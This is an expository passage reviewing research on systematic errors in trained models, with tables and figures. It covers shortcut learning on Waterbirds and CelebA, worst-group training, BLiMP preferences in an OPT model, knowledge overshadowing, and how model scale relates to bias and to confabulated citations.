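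Additional L-shaped examples didn't help with invented verbs whose consonant changes don't exist in Spanish. Stem accuracy on these verbs fell from 43–49% to 32–42% as the L-shaped share rose from 10% to 90%. The errors gathered in different places depending on the design. With 10% L-shaped verbs, the three fixed-position designs got 79–88% of the subjunctive stems right but only 0–4% of those in the "I" form. The other two designs got about half of each right.

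### Data against architecture in image models

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared changing a network's training data with changing its architecture. They measured error consistency (κ) between a standard ResNet-50 and four other networks. Three had different architectures but the same ImageNet training data. The fourth was another ResNet-50, trained on Stylized-ImageNet, in which the style of a painting replaces each photograph's texture.

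| Network compared with the standard ResNet-50 | Sketches | Painted style | Edges | Silhouettes | Conflicting shape and texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same data | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Vision Transformer, same data | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9, same data | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

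Changing the training data altered the errors more than switching to VGG-16 or to a Transformer did, although the difference was tiny on silhouettes. But the errors of BagNet-9, which classifies a picture from very small patches, matched ResNet-50's even less on average (0.28) than those of the network trained on different data (0.31). So data matters more than architecture only when the architectures are flexible enough to learn much the same things.

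Geirhos and colleagues hypothesise that flexible networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts, such as recognising objects by their texture. The low κ values may also have another cause. κ can't reach 1 when two networks differ in accuracy, so it would be low on painted pictures if training on such pictures simply made the second ResNet-50 better at them.

### A language model that settles on the wrong sentence

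To study when errors set in, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a version of Meta's OPT language model on 100 million words. They tested copies saved from step 100 to step 30,800 on the 67 sentence types in BLiMP. For each type, they compared the total perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts a sentence) of the 1,000 acceptable sentences with that of the 1,000 unacceptable ones.

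The model favoured the acceptable sentences both early and late in training for 34 types. For another nine, it favoured the unacceptable sentences early and the acceptable ones late. For the remaining 24, more than a third of all types, it favoured the unacceptable sentences in both periods, although for one of these it favoured the acceptable sentences by the last few copies. No type went from right to wrong. A few very surprising sentences can dominate a total, so the model can have a wrong preference by this measure without getting most of the pairs wrong.

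Manna and colleagues dated the change to the step where the average gap before it differed most from the average gap after it. On average, this was around step 5,500 for the persistent errors, 7,400 for the types that were right throughout and 20,400 for the late corrections. They infer that the model settles much of its grammar, right or wrong, by about step 7,000. With a second method, the change fell between steps 6,200 and 7,000 for all three groups, so the exact timing depends on the method.

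One proposed explanation is that a model first learns which words commonly follow each other, and this can mislead it when an acceptable sentence contains an unusual word pair. For example, "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is acceptable and "Patrick is about to talk to" is not, but "is about" is 649 times as common as "is irritating" in a large collection of American English. If the model relies on word pairs early in training, it will favour the wrong sentence. The evidence against that choice depends on words further apart, and it comes later and is weaker.

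Manna and colleagues checked this by judging, type by type, which sentence the word pairs favoured. They set aside ten of the 24 persistent errors because the model's preference was too weak or the sentences were badly matched. The explanation fitted 12 of the remaining 14, and all 30 of the types they considered that the model got right throughout. They knew the model's results when they made these judgments, which makes a good fit easier to find. They plan to build an actual word-pair model from the same text and compare its predictions with OPT's.

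Such a model would still only show a correlation. A direct test would be to edit the training text, for example by removing many of the sentences with "is about", and check whether the preference reverses. It is also unclear how much these errors depend on the scoring method. Much larger models scored below chance on the same contrast in FreqBLiMP when White and Arase compared sentence probabilities.

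### Competition between patterns

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, did control the competing pattern. They trained language models on artificial statements in pairs of similar types, one between two and 100 times as common as the other. Every statement was true in the sense that the data never contradicted itself. The models still gave the commoner type's answer to prompts for the rarer one, and did so at a rate of roughly

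R = α × log(P / P₀),

where P is the ratio between the two types, and α and P₀ are constants. Strictly, R is this rate divided by the model's accuracy on the commoner type. Going from 2:1 to 20:1 therefore raises R as much as going from 5:1 to 50:1. In an example from ordinary language, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea named Kim Jong Un, apparently because "North Korea" outweighed "singer".

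A wrong pattern can survive training even if it is no more common than the correct one. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on 5,000 mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability assigned to it and to every wrong solution his error generator could have produced. A model that copied the training frequencies would score 50%.

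When the errors were random, the largest of the four main models (86 million weights) gave the correct solution 59.0%. When they all followed one consistent false rule, it gave the correct solution 48.8%, or 49.3% among problems whose two solutions were equally long. Training therefore partly filtered out random mistakes but not consistent ones. However, the model favoured the correct solution (55.6%) over a false rule that changed only the first multiplication, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.

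Well-known wrong options can also compete with the right answer. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that 22 language models favor well-known options in multiple-choice questions, where the right option is often more obscure than the wrong ones. Questions with obscure answers may be harder anyway, so the error rate on an ordinary test can't show how many of the errors this preference causes.

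### When more examples help

The obvious remedy for a cluster of errors is to add examples of the failing category. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* by fine-tuning classifiers on chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, online comments and coloured digits. They kept the training set size fixed while raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

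Adding training examples from a group improved accuracy for some groups but not others. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it was fine-tuned without them. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not it was fine-tuned on any. More data also made no difference for patients with support devices, although they made up less than 20% of the initial training set. Neither a group's original share of the data nor the model's original accuracy on it reliably predicted whether more examples would help.

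Alloula and colleagues propose that how much training examples from one group help another depends on how differently the network represents the groups. Suppose that, among images with the same diagnosis, the distributions of two groups' representations differ by at most ε in total variation (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event). Then, whatever rule the last layer applies, its accuracy on the two groups differs by at most ε for that diagnosis. When ε is small, an example from one group is nearly as useful for the other. If the network separates the groups clearly, each may need its own examples.

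In the experiments, groups that the network separated more were more affected by their share of the data. But every model had already trained on a random sample that included both groups, so "0%" means no further examples from a group. The results could differ for a category that the model has never trained on.

### Shortcuts and training for the worst category

Researchers often study shortcuts with Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. The training set of 4,795 pictures has only 56 water birds on land. A network can do well on average by using the background to classify the bird, but it then fails on birds shown against the less common background.

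A model does worse on its worst category when the shortcut is more reliable in the training data. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), ordinary training reached 64.9% accuracy on the worst category when the background matched the bird in 95% of training pictures, and 46.4% when it always matched. The lower figure could also come from a shortage of examples, since a training set with no mismatched pictures has no water birds on land. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) adds evidence that shortage is not the only cause. Accuracy on the minority categories was especially low when the misleading feature was simple, such as the brightness of the background or the opacity of a watermark.

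Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a category of 56 pictures has little influence on it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead minimised the average loss of whichever category was doing worst:

minimise over models f: max over categories k of (1/nₖ) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summing over the items in category k.

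This did little at first on two of their three datasets. A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, so its loss is near zero in every category and the formula has nothing left to improve. The errors appear only on new examples. The method worked once the researchers stopped the networks from fitting the training set so closely, either by ending training early or by heavily penalising large weights. These are the results with early stopping, compared with ordinary training to the end:

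| Dataset | Ordinary: overall | Ordinary: worst category | Worst-category training: overall | Worst-category training: worst category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Blond or dark hair (CelebA) | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Sagawa and colleagues report that the new method lowers overall accuracy by 1–3 points, but they compare it with ordinary training that also stopped early. Compared with the full ordinary training in the table, the new method lowers overall accuracy on Waterbirds by 4.1 points. Penalising large weights lowered it less on that dataset, to 96.6%, with 84.6% accuracy on the worst category.

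A three-point drop in overall accuracy can mean many more errors. Blond men, the category in CelebA with the lowest accuracy, make up about 0.85% of its training data. If the test set has the same mix, then per 10,000 portraits the new method makes about 40 fewer errors on blond men and about 340 more on everyone else. The new method is better only if an error on a blond man does more than about eight times as much harm as an error on someone else.

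Later methods need fewer labels than worst-category training, which requires the category of every training item. One such method keeps an ordinarily trained network and retrains only its last layer on a smaller labelled set. In a comparison in *SAGE* (2026), it reached 92.9% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds category and 93.3% overall, against 89.9% and 92.0% for worst-category training. The earlier layers must therefore have represented the birds well enough before retraining, and the last layer had relied too much on the background.

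Another method, Just Train Twice, trains a network once, then trains again with extra weight on the items the first network got wrong. It needs no category labels for the training data, but researchers normally use some category labels to choose its settings. Its accuracy on the worst CelebA category was 81.1% with those labels but 40.6% without them, about the same as ordinary training. The method therefore still depended on someone knowing which category to check.

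### Larger models

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 openly available models that match images with descriptions. The models had between 63 million and 3.6 billion weights. The tests used ImageNet, the CelebA hair-colour task, and UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures with two misleading features. For example, a country car such as a pickup may appear on a city street beside a traffic light.

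| Rank correlation with | ImageNet, overall accuracy | CelebA, worst category | UrbanCars, worst category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Model size had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy on UrbanCars pictures where the background and the other object both matched the car, but only 0.16 where both conflicted with it. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet scored 31%, 74% and 86% on the worst UrbanCars category. The model with the highest ImageNet score got 74%, so choosing by overall accuracy would miss the model that scored 86%.

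In 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size, the larger one was better on ImageNet 25 times. On the worst UrbanCars category, it was better 12 times and worse 13 times, with an average loss of 4.2 points. In one series, accuracy went from 72.8% to 48.8%, then 70.0% and 78.4% as the models grew. The effect of size looks more unpredictable than steadily harmful. Wording the descriptions with a different set of 80 templates raised the correlation between size and worst-category accuracy on UrbanCars from 0.05 to 0.19.

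Sarridis and colleagues recommend carefully filtered training data because models trained on one filtered collection averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst UrbanCars category, while models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size averaged 54.1%. They attribute the gap to filtering alone, but the two groups of models also differed in architecture. Models trained on MetaCLIP2, another curated collection of about the same size, averaged only 49.7%.

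Evidence on how model size affects accuracy on rare facts is conflicting. In the experiments with competing statements, Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to give the more common answer. However, those models were trained on a small artificial dataset, and the largest had far more weights than such a dataset requires.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found the opposite with models trained on ordinary text. They asked 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For 16 of the models, with 1 to 405 billion weights, they fitted the formula

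quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of weights, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality. In the middle of the curve, a Llama model with ten times as many weights scored about 0.22 higher, while ten times as much literature on a topic added about 0.08. By those figures, making a model ten times larger helps about as much as having 600 times as much literature.

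Both results could be right, since recalling a reference and choosing between two competing answers are different tasks. But even if Smith and colleagues' formula holds, the gap between common and rare topics won't necessarily shrink as models get larger. Suppose the input to σ is two units higher for a common topic than for a rare one. A small model might score 0.12 on the common topic and 0.02 on the rare one, a larger model 0.73 and 0.27, and a much larger one 0.98 and 0.88. The gap would grow from 0.10 to 0.46 before shrinking back to 0.10.
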